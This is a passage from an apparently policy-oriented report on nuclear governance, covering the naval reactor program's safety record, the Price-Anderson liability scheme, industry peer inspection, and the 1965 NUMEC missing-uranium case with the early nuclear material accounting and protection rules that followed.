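A record of zero accidents leaves some uncertainty about the underlying risk. If accidents happened independently and at a constant rate, zero in 7,600 reactor-years would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate as high as 3 ÷ 7,600, or about one in 2,500 reactor-years. With 97 reactors in operation, that upper limit would mean an accident about every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the accident count alone can't establish that.

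The safety record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968, and their reactors remain on the seabed. The Navy's inquiry found that *Thresher* most probably sank because a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. The reactor apparently shut down during the flooding, and the crew couldn't restore propulsion in time. The shutdown affected the crew's chance of survival, although the sinking was not a reactor accident in the usual sense.

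Outsiders have checked parts of the record. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have surveyed harbors and sites and found no discernible environmental effect from the ships. A 2022 Johns Hopkins University study of more than 370,000 shipyard workers found no cancer risks linked to their radiation exposure, as did earlier studies of submariners and shipyard workers. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which was then severely criticizing the Department of Energy's weapons plants, told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at the naval program's laboratories and sites.

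The auditors were less favorable on cost. In 1998 they estimated that a nuclear-powered carrier cost about 58 percent more over its life than a conventional one. The program's 2025 account of itself cites the amount of oil a conventional carrier burns from an audit of the two types' cost-effectiveness, but leaves out the cost comparison. The program's own publications give accurate figures but a rather selective picture.

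### When contractors and crews falsify the work

In the worst documented case, the metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified results from 1985 to 2017 for steel submarine hull castings that had failed strength and toughness tests. The shipbuilders and the Navy accepted the castings until a colleague at the foundry noticed altered records. Bradken, which by then owned the foundry, settled for $10.9 million in 2020, and a court sentenced the metallurgist to prison in 2022.

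The large firms have also had failures. In 2018 inspectors found defective welds in missile tubes that BWXT had made for new American and British submarines. In 2024 Newport News told the Navy that some of its workers had knowingly violated welding procedures, and the Navy traced suspect welds to three ships in service and to vessels in the yard.

These failures concerned hulls, missile tubes and other shipyard welding, for which other Navy offices had the main responsibility. Some of the companies involved also do reactor work, and Naval Reactors may supervise them better than those offices do. The public cases can't establish this, because outsiders would be much less likely to hear of a defect in a classified reactor component than of one in a hull casting.

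Crews have falsified reactor records too. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and made up the results. The Navy removed the captain from command. The case shows that the program's own examinations can catch misconduct that extensive training doesn't prevent.

### Expertise, a single customer, and secrecy

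The program attributes its success to strong central technical leadership, thorough training, cautious design and individual responsibility. Its defenders often add that a single expert customer can insist on quality in ways a regulator overseeing many companies cannot.

Having one state customer is not enough to make reactors safe. The Soviet Navy also bought all its submarine reactors from a state program and kept the work secret, yet it had several serious accidents. A coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 fatally irradiated members of the crew, and an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985 killed ten people. In the United States, a small Army reactor in Idaho that the government owned and a contractor operated for the AEC exploded in 1961, killing three men. The difference in Rickover's program was more likely its technical standards, its training and its engineers'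 authority to reject work.

The Navy also has unusually strong reasons to use that authority. Its crews sleep close to the reactor and depend on it for power, and an accident could close foreign ports to the whole fleet. The gap between private and public loss that weakened the AEC's "prudent businessmen" policy is much smaller here, because the Navy, as the customer, would suffer much of the harm. A government that only bought access to an AI model would have less reason and less power to examine how the developer guarded the weights than the Navy has to examine a reactor it owns.

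The objection to the program is that the office responsible for delivering reactors also sets the standards, inspects the work and decides what the public may know. Personal relationships can make this worse. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover, by then retired, for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, the owner of Electric Boat. The gifts don't show that he went easy on the company, since he had been one of its harshest critics, but they do show how much the arrangement relied on his judgment.

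The central claim about accidents is credible despite this objection, because a large release of radioactivity would be hard to hide from harbor surveys, foreign governments and thousands of sailors. Near misses, waived requirements and recurring defects would be much easier to conceal, and outsiders would need to see them to judge whether the safety margin is growing or shrinking. The program may well deserve its reputation, but the public has to take much of the explanation for it on trust.

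### Britain adds a license

Britain also has private companies build its nuclear submarines, but it requires them to hold nuclear site licenses. BAE Systems holds one for its shipyard at Barrow, Rolls-Royce for its reactor and fuel plants in Derby, and Babcock for the dockyards at Devonport and Rosyth. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 exempts the Ministry of Defence, so the naval base at Faslane needs no license, although a company doing similar work on its own site would need one.

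These licensees answer to two regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the ministry and also regulates civilian power stations, enforces a standard set of license conditions and can stop unsafe work or prosecute. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the ministry, oversees the naval reactor and the weapons, including design matters outside the civil license. Once a submarine goes to sea, its reactor is outside the licensing system.

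The public did not learn of a fault at Vulcan, a naval test reactor in Scotland, for two years, although regulators knew about it. Rolls-Royce operated Vulcan for the Ministry of Defence on an unlicensed defense site. In January 2012 instruments detected low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water, which came from a tiny breach in the fuel's metal cladding. Nobody was hurt. The ministry informed regulators that year but did not tell Parliament until March 2014, when it also announced that it would spend about £120 million on refueling the submarine HMS *Vanguard* as a precaution.

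The state owned the sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, but private contractors managed them from 1993. AWE has held civil site licenses since 1997, and in 2012 the civil regulator served it an improvement notice over corroded structural steel in a building that handled enriched uranium. By 2020 the managing consortium consisted of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco. That November the ministry announced that it would end their contract early, and on 1 July 2021 it took direct ownership of the operating company.

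The ministry said that the change would simplify its relationship with AWE, make it more agile in managing the deterrent, and give better value for money. It had recently committed to a new warhead, and it had reason to doubt that private management was protecting it from financial risk. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported that a warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was more than six years late and that its cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion. Under its contracts, the ministry had to bear most of the increase. If the state would pay for overruns anyway, it gained little from having a consortium manage the work.

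AWE kept its site licenses after the takeover, and the civil regulator continued to inspect its safety. Later the same month, the ministry also bought Sheffield Forgemasters, a private steelmaker whose heavy forgings and castings go into the submarines, to secure a supplier it could not easily replace.

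## Nuclear liability since 1957

The government owned the Navy's reactors and could pay for an accident itself. If a privately owned civilian reactor had an accident, ordinary law would require the utility and its suppliers to compensate anyone they harmed, but they could not buy nearly enough insurance for that. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which sets money aside for victims and limits what the industry must pay. The Act is still in force, and several proposals for AI liability borrow from it.

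### The bargain of 1957

In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. American insurers were willing to cover $60 million, and could offer that much only by forming pools in which each company took a small part of the risk. Insurers normally rely on a long record of losses and on many customers to share them, which the nuclear industry lacked.

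Manufacturers also worried that a company that sold a utility one component could face claims larger than the company's value if the component caused an accident. Power companies and suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the NRC. These firms had an interest in saying so, but the possible damage did exceed the available insurance.

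The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the insurance the market offered. The government promised up to $500 million more per accident, and the Act capped the industry's liability for each accident at the combined $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars. Congress said it wanted to protect the public and "to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry", and both reasons remain in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's edition of the law.

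Congress intended the government's share to shrink. From 1965 the indemnity fell by a dollar for each dollar of new private insurance. In 1975 Congress also required every owner of a large reactor to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after a serious accident anywhere in the country. When the NRC licensed the 80th such reactor in November 1982, these commitments reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, they equaled the old limit of $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors ended.

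### How the money would flow today

The owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance for the site, regardless of how many reactors it has, and this insurance pays first after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of this insurance.

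If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* limits each reactor's share to $158,026,000 per accident. The backgrounder counts 95 reactors in the pool, of which 94 are operating and one is a closed unit at San Onofre, California. The total follows from a short formula:

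total cover = primary insurance + (number of reactors × maximum later payment per reactor)

$500 million + (95 × $158.026 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

If claims and legal costs exceed this sum, the NRC can add a 5 percent surcharge to the later payments, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

Each reactor that leaves the pool reduces its cover by $158 million, and the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. The pool would also need more than six years to collect its full amount, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Congress set this limit to keep an accident at one company from ruining others. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated from company accounts that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that above this range some small companies and owners of several reactors might be unable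 to pay.

The companies owe nothing beyond the cap. If a court finds that claims may exceed it, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. Congress has committed itself to "full and prompt compensation", but the Act does not specify where the money would come from, so victims would depend on a later vote.

That vote might well be necessary after a severe accident. Arceneaux and colleagues took the most extreme accident from each of a set of risk studies that reactor owners had submitted to the NRC, and found off-site costs between $6 billion and $57 billion. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The service calculated that if three American reactors at one site failed in the same way, reactor owners would have to contribute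 a total of $47.8 billion because they would owe a contribution for each reactor, but this would cover only about half of damage on the scale of Fukushima's.

The authority to bring new reactors into the scheme expires periodically. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065, after earlier extensions of 20 years or less. A 2021 draft of Arceneaux and colleagues' report had recommended only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as old reactors closed and new designs appeared. Reactors already in the scheme stay covered for as long as they operate.

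### One payer, and what victims give up

The same fund pays for a nuclear accident, whoever causes it. The reactor owner's cover extends to anyone who may be legally liable, including companies that have no contract with the owner. In 1957, senators discussed an extreme case in which an airline neglects an engine and its plane crashes into a reactor. The fund would pay the victims and protect the airline too. This arrangement spares victims from working out which supplier was at fault and whether it has any money. It also removes most of the suppliers' financial exposure to claims from the public.

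For the worst accidents, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses. The NRC first has to declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release beyond the site that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. No court can review its decision. Once the NRC has made the declaration:

- the owner cannot argue that nobody was negligent, or that the victim was partly to blame;
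- charities and government bodies cannot claim immunity;
- victims can sue up to three years after they learn of an injury and its cause, however long ago the accident happened.

Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their injury, which is often impossible for cancer. Suppose an accident raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 120. The chance that the accident caused any one patient's cancer is one in six, but most state courts require proof that it was more likely than not the cause. All 120 patients could lose their cases, although the accident caused 20 of the cancers. In 1990 a presidential commission proposed compensating patients in proportion to the probability that the accident caused their cancer. Congress held hearings but did not adopt the idea.

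In exchange for an assured fund, victims lose the right to pursue the companies for anything above the cap. They can't claim on their own insurance, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If claims may exceed the cap, a court must approve a plan for sharing the money before more than 15 percent of it is paid out. The Act also bars punitive damages against anyone for whom the government is obliged to pay, although courts disagree about whether this protects companies when only private money would be used. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, reasoning that it was a rational way to encourage private nuclear power.

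The liability scheme's largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Adjusters were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owner kept its legal defenses, and the last lawsuits ended only in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses, which was well within the site's own insurance of $140 million. No American accident has yet required payments from the other reactor owners. The emergency payments worked well, but the accident provides little evidence of how the scheme would handle a large release.

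### Contractors and misconduct

The Act is much more generous to companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. They do not buy nuclear liability insurance or contribute to any pool. The department must indemnify them for all their liability to the public, up to a limit that was $16.6 billion after the 2023 inflation adjustment. The promises to naval contractors described earlier are similar.

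The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct, as the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) confirms. This is meant to ensure that victims are paid without a dispute over the contractor's state of mind. But the government could achieve that by paying victims first and then recovering the money from such a contractor. According to the department, a separate indemnity for hazardous defense work excludes gross negligence and willful misconduct.

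Penalties have to provide the deterrent that liability otherwise would. The department can fine an indemnified contractor for breaking its nuclear safety rules, but a nonprofit's fines cannot exceed its fees for the year. Directors and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal charges.

Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, shows how the two systems work together. Rockwell International, which ran the plant from 1975 to 1989, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes there and paid an $18.5 million fine. Nearby landowners had sued over plutonium that escaped from the site, and their case settled for $375 million. The government bore the cost of the settlement.

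The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told the department that without this indemnity the potential liability was "simply too great for most contractors". The group represents firms that benefit from the indemnity, but the insurers' behavior supports its argument. American Nuclear Insurers has routinely refused to cover the department's contractors, citing old contamination and a history of lawsuits. In 1998 it estimated that any cover it did offer would not exceed $200 million, about 2 percent of the indemnity at the time. The department calculated that premiums for 60 main contractors would cost it between $30 million and $120 million a year.

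Courts have tended to widen the indemnity. Cotter Corporation bought radioactive waste for its own commercial use and later sought reimbursement for settling lawsuits over it. The department argued that Cotter's link to the government contractor that had produced the waste was too remote. In February 2025 a federal appeals court took a broad view of when a company without a government contract can benefit from the indemnity, according to the National Law Review's *Expanded Interpretation of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign*.

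### The gap at the uranium plants

The NRC's liability scheme does not cover the two private plants that hold weapons-grade uranium, at Erwin and Lynchburg. Its rules require financial protection for reactors, plants that make fuel from plutonium, and uranium enrichment plants. The Erwin and Lynchburg plants make fuel from uranium enriched elsewhere.

The operator of the Erwin plant therefore needs neither liability insurance nor an indemnity to keep its license, as the NRC official Ramsey explained in *Price Anderson Act* (2010), an email to colleagues. According to answers attached to the email, the plant's loss of its cover from American Nuclear Insurers was no legal ground for revoking the license, because the safety program protects people and insurance only provides money after the damage. The NRC can extend the requirement to plants like Erwin. It considered doing so after it brought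 in the plutonium plants in 1977, but saw no apparent need after studying the likely consequences of accidents.

The contractor indemnity fills much of this gap. It applies to work for the Department of Energy at an NRC-licensed plant if the NRC's own scheme does not cover that work, so it should cover making naval fuel under a department contract. It would not ordinarily cover purely commercial work in the same building. The terms depend on who owns the uranium being processed, as the accounting rules of the 1960s did.

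The NRC's reasoning makes sense for accidents, since a fuel plant contains far less radioactivity than a reactor that has been running. But it does not address theft. If someone stole enough uranium from Erwin to make a bomb, the harm could exceed that of any reactor accident, and no NRC rule requires the company to show it could pay for any of the damage.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Act call it a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for protection against the largest accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues described its cost to the public as negligible. Both can be right, since an unpaid guarantee has value even in years when nobody claims on it. For one reactor, the yearly value is roughly:

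chance of an accident that exceeds the cap × average damage above the cap

If an accident costing $57 billion, about $40 billion above the cap, happened once in a million reactor-years, the guarantee would be worth $40,000 a year per reactor. If it happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the guarantee would be worth $400,000 a year per reactor. There have been too few large accidents to tell which rate is closer to the true one.

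Published estimates of the subsidy from the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums that insurers charged for smaller losses to infer the cost of covering larger ones. They valued the subsidy under the 1988 version of the Act at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and reduced it to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new reactor. The lower figures suggest that the cap does little to reduce the apparent cost of nuclear electricity. Companies might still have refused to build reactors without it, because a liability with a small average cost can carry a risk of bankruptcy.

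The Department of Energy argues that indemnifying its contractors mostly changes how the government pays. It already reimburses their allowable costs, so without the indemnity it would end up paying for whatever insurance they could find.

The pool gives owners a stake in one another's safety, as the Act's defenders point out, but it adds very little to an owner's incentive to keep its own reactor safe. If an accident exhausts the pool, a company with one reactor pays about $166 million, including the surcharge, whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. That is about 1 percent of the total cover.

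Owners have reasons besides liability to prevent accidents. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, more than 20 times what the public received in claims, and the company lost a nearly new reactor. The NRC now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, which reduces the owner's loss, but a meltdown is still a financial disaster for the owner. The liability cap is more likely to weaken the incentive to take measures that protect the neighbors but not the plant, such as choosing a remote site or strengthening the containment building. An owner that has already lost its reactor saves nothing by limiting outside damage to $20 billion instead of $50 billion, so those measures depend on the regulator.

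### Do reactor owners police each other?

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and give it a confidential rating. The chief executives learn the results together. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer for damage to their own plants, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

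INPO has sometimes forced a change that a company was resisting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. Early in 1988, INPO's president told the owner's directors that their senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running.

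The pooled payments probably do not explain why the utilities set up INPO. In 1979 an owner stood to lose at most $5 million per reactor from someone else's accident, and Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing under the Act. They had more to fear from the public and the NRC, since a second accident might have closed every reactor in the country. The payments have since grown large enough for executives to notice, but only after the utilities were already in the habit of inspecting one another.

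That system has also missed serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel at the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressurized water. The corrosion had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

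## Missing uranium and the start of material accounting, 1965 to 1980

The AEC trusted its licensees to act as "prudent businessmen" until spring 1965, when NUMEC, a private licensee in Apollo, Pennsylvania, was trying to close a large government contract and could not account for a substantial amount of highly enriched uranium. What happened to the uranium is still in dispute. The case led the AEC to require licensees to keep proper accounts of their nuclear material, and rules on guards, fences and alarms followed in the 1970s.

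### The shortage on the rocket contract

In September 1962 NUMEC agreed to make fuel particles for the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, a subcontractor in the government's program to build a nuclear rocket engine. Nobody had made such particles on a production scale. Workers turned HEU into uranium carbide, crushed and melted it, ground it into fine grains and coated the grains with carbon. NUMEC called this "an extremely dirty and dusty process". Much of the output failed to meet specification and went through the plant again, losing more material each time.

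NUMEC received about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235 for the job and delivered about 713 kilograms as finished product. By the end of April 1965, it had to return or pay for the other 300 kilograms. By then it had declared losses of about 33 kilograms, but the AEC's inventory indicated about 53. NUMEC rejected that count because it left out some 700 used air filters containing uranium dust.

NUMEC eventually settled, paying roughly $929,000, including interest and use charges, for a final shortage of about 67 kilograms of uranium. The General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded in its 1967 review that the settlement reasonably protected the government's financial interest. The 1955 policy had therefore worked as a way of collecting debts, but the payment did not show whether the uranium was in the filters, in the ground or in someone else's hands.

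In November 1965 a team from AEC headquarters tried to reconstruct every loss since the plant opened in 1957, and put the total at 178 kilograms of uranium-235. The team could attribute 84.2 kilograms to known causes, such as accidents, buried waste and discharges into sewers, which left 93.8 kilograms unexplained. Published figures vary partly because writers use different totals. Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the whole 178 kilograms as missing.

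### Suggestions instead of requirements

The shortage should not have surprised the AEC, whose staff had been finding faults in NUMEC's accounts for almost five years. The General Accounting Office reviewed the staff's surveys one by one.

| Survey or visit | What AEC staff found | How the AEC responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | NUMEC could not tell where in the plant losses occurred | Notified NUMEC that it needed controls |
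| 1961 | Great improvement | Wrote that NUMEC met AEC requirements, and made several suggestions |
| May to August 1962 | Incomplete ledgers, and no physical inventory for 14 months | Withheld the report from NUMEC, and suggested changes in October |
| February 1963 | Significant progress, after a one-day visit | Called the performance "very commendable" |
| July and August 1963 | Poor records of movements inside the plant | "Strongly suggested" written documents |
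| February 1964 | Mislabeled containers, and uranium from several contracts mixed together | Called the controls inadequate and warned that it might stop NUMEC from receiving material |
| September 1964 | A gap of 88 kilograms of uranium on the rocket contract | Postponed the audit at NUMEC's request, then canceled it |

The AEC had legal authority to regulate against losses, but it mostly relied on encouragement. It would find serious weaknesses in a detailed survey, offer a compliment after a short visit, and then find similar weaknesses in the next detailed survey. NUMEC, like other licensees, had no clear standard to meet. The auditors thought the AEC should have considered stationing an inspector at the plant.

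NUMEC objected that this history was unfair. It said its work kept changing, so its accounts had to change too, and a repeated recommendation might reflect "a continuously moving target" rather than a continuing failure. The objection has some merit, since several of NUMEC's contracts were the first of their kind. But the AEC first told NUMEC in 1960 to find out where its losses occurred, and it was still recommending improvements on the same point in January 1967. The auditors concluded that NUMEC had not made a sustained effort.

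### Why the records could not answer the question

Operators can locate a loss by dividing a plant into "material balance areas", each with its own account. When a batch moves from one area to the next, they record the transfer in both accounts. If they then take inventory of each area separately, a shortage shows up in the area where it occurred.

NUMEC had such areas on paper, but during the rocket contract it took inventories only for the plant as a whole, so it could not assign a shortage to one area. Workers filled in a form for each transfer, but foremen let the forms pile up, and some disappeared before anyone entered them in the ledger. Supervisors also destroyed many production records in a "clean up" during a strike in early 1964; the AEC's report called the destruction inadvertent. NUMEC had buried contaminated waste each year from 1961 to 1963, and its records of burials during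 the rocket contract did not show how much uranium the waste contained. It dug up two of the pits in 1965 and eventually recovered about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

The accounts for individual contracts were no more reliable. On the rocket contract, NUMEC returned more total uranium than it had received, but about 67 kilograms less uranium-235, so it must have included uranium of lower enrichment from other work. A shortage on one contract could therefore reflect a loss on another, and the rocket contract may have been where several years of losses were discovered.

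### Balancing the books

The basic calculation in material accounting resembles a bank statement. NUMEC's plant started empty, so everything it had received and not shipped should still have been there. In kilograms of uranium-235, from the start of operations to the end of 1966:

received − shipped − in stock = lost

21,750 − 19,865 − 1,625 = 260

The loss was about 1.2 percent of receipts. For a later period, the plant would add its opening stock to the receipts.

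The 260 kilograms described as "lost" include dust, waste water and other losses that the plant knew about, so "lost" does not mean stolen. Subtracting these leaves what accountants call "material unaccounted for", which can come from measurement errors, bookkeeping mistakes, unnoticed losses or theft. The calculation cannot separate these causes.

A loss of 1.2 percent, tolerable in many industries, was serious for NUMEC because weapons require so little uranium. The AEC believed that a skilled group could make a crude weapon from about 17 kilograms, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material* (1973). That amount was less than a tenth of 1 percent of what NUMEC had received. Dividing the total shortage of 260 kilograms by 17 would overstate the number of possible weapons, because the total covers all enrichments, including power-station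 fuel that is useless for a weapon. But the uranium for the rocket contract was about 93 percent enriched, and the shortage on that contract alone would have been enough for about four crude weapons.

### How much a balance can detect

Every figure in the balance is a measurement. To find the uranium-235 in a container, a technician weighs the contents, analyzes a sample for uranium and measures its enrichment. This works well for a uniform powder but badly for a drum of rags, sludge and old filters, where one handful may contain far more uranium than the next. In 1964 AEC inspectors found more uranium at NUMEC than the company was responsible for under some of its scrap contracts, so the errors could produce an apparent surplus as well as a shortage.

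If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

error of the balance = √(opening stock error² + receipts error² + shipments error² + closing stock error²)

A plant needs an alarm threshold, meaning the smallest unexplained shortage that requires an investigation. Measurement error alone would trigger an investigation after about half of all inventories if the threshold were zero, and after about 2 percent if it were twice the standard error.

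About half of NUMEC's uranium was in scrap in spring 1967. Suppose a plant has 800 kilograms of uranium-235 in scrap, estimated with a standard error of 2 percent, or 16 kilograms. If the plant investigates only when a shortage reaches two standard errors, its threshold would be 32 kilograms, even if every other measurement were perfect. A thief who took five kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from about 2 percent to about 5 percent. If the plant could reduce the standard error to 1.5 kilograms, the threshold would fall to three kilograms, and the same theft would trigger an alarm about nine times in ten.

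The strictest US rules now apply at "formula quantities" of five kilograms of uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium, roughly a third of what the AEC thought a crude weapon required. The lower threshold provides a useful margin against a thief who collects material from more than one place, but it also requires more accurate accounting than a large plant full of scrap may be able to achieve.

Government plants had the same difficulty. In August 1977 the Department of Energy's predecessor and the NRC published figures for unaccounted-for material that differed from those they had given Congress. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) attributed the difference partly to contractors' data from the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which did not separate low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Two years later, GAO's *U.S. Safeguards Cannot Assure That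 Diversions of Weapons-Usable Material Will Be Detected* concluded that enough material for a weapon could disappear without timely detection from federal reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium and uranium from spent fuel.

### Process loss or diversion?

In December 1965, NUMEC offered an explanation for the roughly 55 kilograms of uranium unaccounted for on the rocket contract. It thought the dusty process might have lost as much as 30 kilograms and suggested that its scrap business might explain the rest. NUMEC had assumed that recovering uranium from scrap lost 1.5 percent of the material, but two later jobs that it kept separate had lost 4.1 and about 3.0 percent. If the true rate was 3.5 percent, NUMEC had lost about 20 kilograms more than it declared on 1,020 kilograms of scrap from other contracts. It could have unknowingly made up the difference by returning uranium that belonged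 to the rocket contract.

The two parts of this explanation cover most of the shortage, and the mixed enrichments in the returned uranium support the second. But both parts depend on estimates that no one could confirm from the records, and NUMEC had an obvious interest in those estimates. The AEC team thought NUMEC's total losses were larger than those of comparable plants, but not unexpectedly so. The team judged this from experience, because the AEC had no standard for an acceptable loss.

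The loss rate is mild evidence in NUMEC's favor. It was about 1.2 percent of receipts up to October 1965 and about the same at the end of 1966, after the AEC had watched the plant closely for a year. Ordinary process losses would rise in proportion to the amount of work, whereas a thief would probably have become more cautious.

The rival theory is that someone diverted HEU to Israel for its nuclear weapons program. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission and knew several Israeli intelligence officials. In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence links visited the plant, officially to discuss plutonium-powered generators. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, add that the plant was easy to rob, that the AEC did not check its regular nuclear shipments to Israel, and that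 unexplained losses continued until 1968. Most of this shows that there was an opportunity to divert HEU, and Shapiro's business in Israel and support for the country are not evidence that he stole anything.

In 1980 a former NUMEC employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like HEU containers onto a truck, with papers for a ship to Israel. The CIA reportedly found traces of HEU near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in 1968. According to Mattson, this uranium was 97.7 percent enriched, a level that only the Portsmouth plant produced and that was used only in American naval fuel, for which NUMEC processed uranium.

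The employee spoke 15 years after the event, and the CIA has not released its analysis of the samples. Traces also cannot show how much uranium reached Israel. If the reported enrichment is right, the traces point to NUMEC's naval work rather than the rocket contract, which used uranium enriched to only 93 percent. A White House aide who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive".

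Shapiro told the FBI that year that he knew of no diversion. The Justice Department never charged him, and he died in 2016. In a secret 1978 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, GAO's auditors said they could not tell whether a diversion had occurred. The CIA and the FBI had refused them documents. GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) explains that the auditors considered these documents vital and thought the agencies had no right to withhold most of them, but could not force their release.

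The AEC's early statements that it had no evidence of theft carry little weight, because hardly anyone had looked. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in June 1966, they asked whether he should have registered as a foreign agent but did not ask about the missing uranium. The FBI was first told to investigate the disappearance in 1976. Process losses probably account for much of the shortage, since the waste and the mixing are well documented, but the records are too poor to rule out that someone also stole enough for a weapon.

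### The end of the 1955 policy

In February 1966 AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility". The 1955 policy had no safeguard against a dishonest firm. A company that colluded with a foreign government could in theory export more uranium than its records showed, and the AEC might not notice.

That April the AEC told its survey teams to examine the causes of losses at private plants as well as the amounts. In May it decided to place more reliance on "positive requirements". On 25 January 1967 it approved new rules for licensees that held more than specified amounts of material. They had to:

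- keep written procedures for controlling and accounting for the material;
- send the AEC a full description of those procedures and identify the essential controls;
- take a physical inventory at least once a year.

The General Accounting Office welcomed the change and thought private ownership made it more urgent, because the accounting terms in government leases and contracts would cover less of the uranium as firms bought their own.

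These requirements governed how a plant kept its books but did not make its measurements more accurate. A thief could also have months to hide or export stolen material before the next yearly inventory. Satisfactory written procedures did not ensure accurate records either. In January 1967 the AEC approved NUMEC's new procedures but rejected its latest inventory because the company had not recorded all its known losses, had used inaccurate labels and had left out about 590 stored filters and other items.

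### Guards, fences and shipments

Accounting can reveal a theft only after it has happened. In 1969 an AEC commissioner warned that a successful theft would create a black market, which could grow very quickly.

The first published standards for physical protection took effect in July 1970 and applied to licensed plants with more than five kilograms of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium. A plant could use the material only inside an enclosed area with controlled access, and had to store it in a locked container or a solid building. It also had to either send a guard or watchman past the stored material at least every four hours or install an alarm that would bring one within 15 minutes. By March 1973, 592 organizations had permission to hold special nuclear material, but only 95 had to meet the AEC's protection requirements. The others held too little material or material of low strategic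 value.

In the summer of 1972, GAO auditors tested three private plants that worked under both licenses and government contracts, and judged protection inadequate at two. At the first, they found 13 weak points in the fence. They removed five screws from a wall panel of a storage building in less than a minute, and cut a 19-inch slit in a sample panel in 30 seconds with ordinary tin cutters. Someone outside could disable one door alarm with a pencil. At the second plant, one person opened a screen into a room full of portable uranium containers in 15 seconds, without tools. The auditors then set off an alarm and waited about half an hour, but nobody came.

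AEC inspectors had recently approved both plants. One inspection had found that the security measures at the first plant "meet or exceed AEC requirements". The inspectors had mainly checked whether each required item was present, whereas the auditors asked whether a thief could get in. The requirements were also so vague that the auditors often could not tell whether a weakness violated them.

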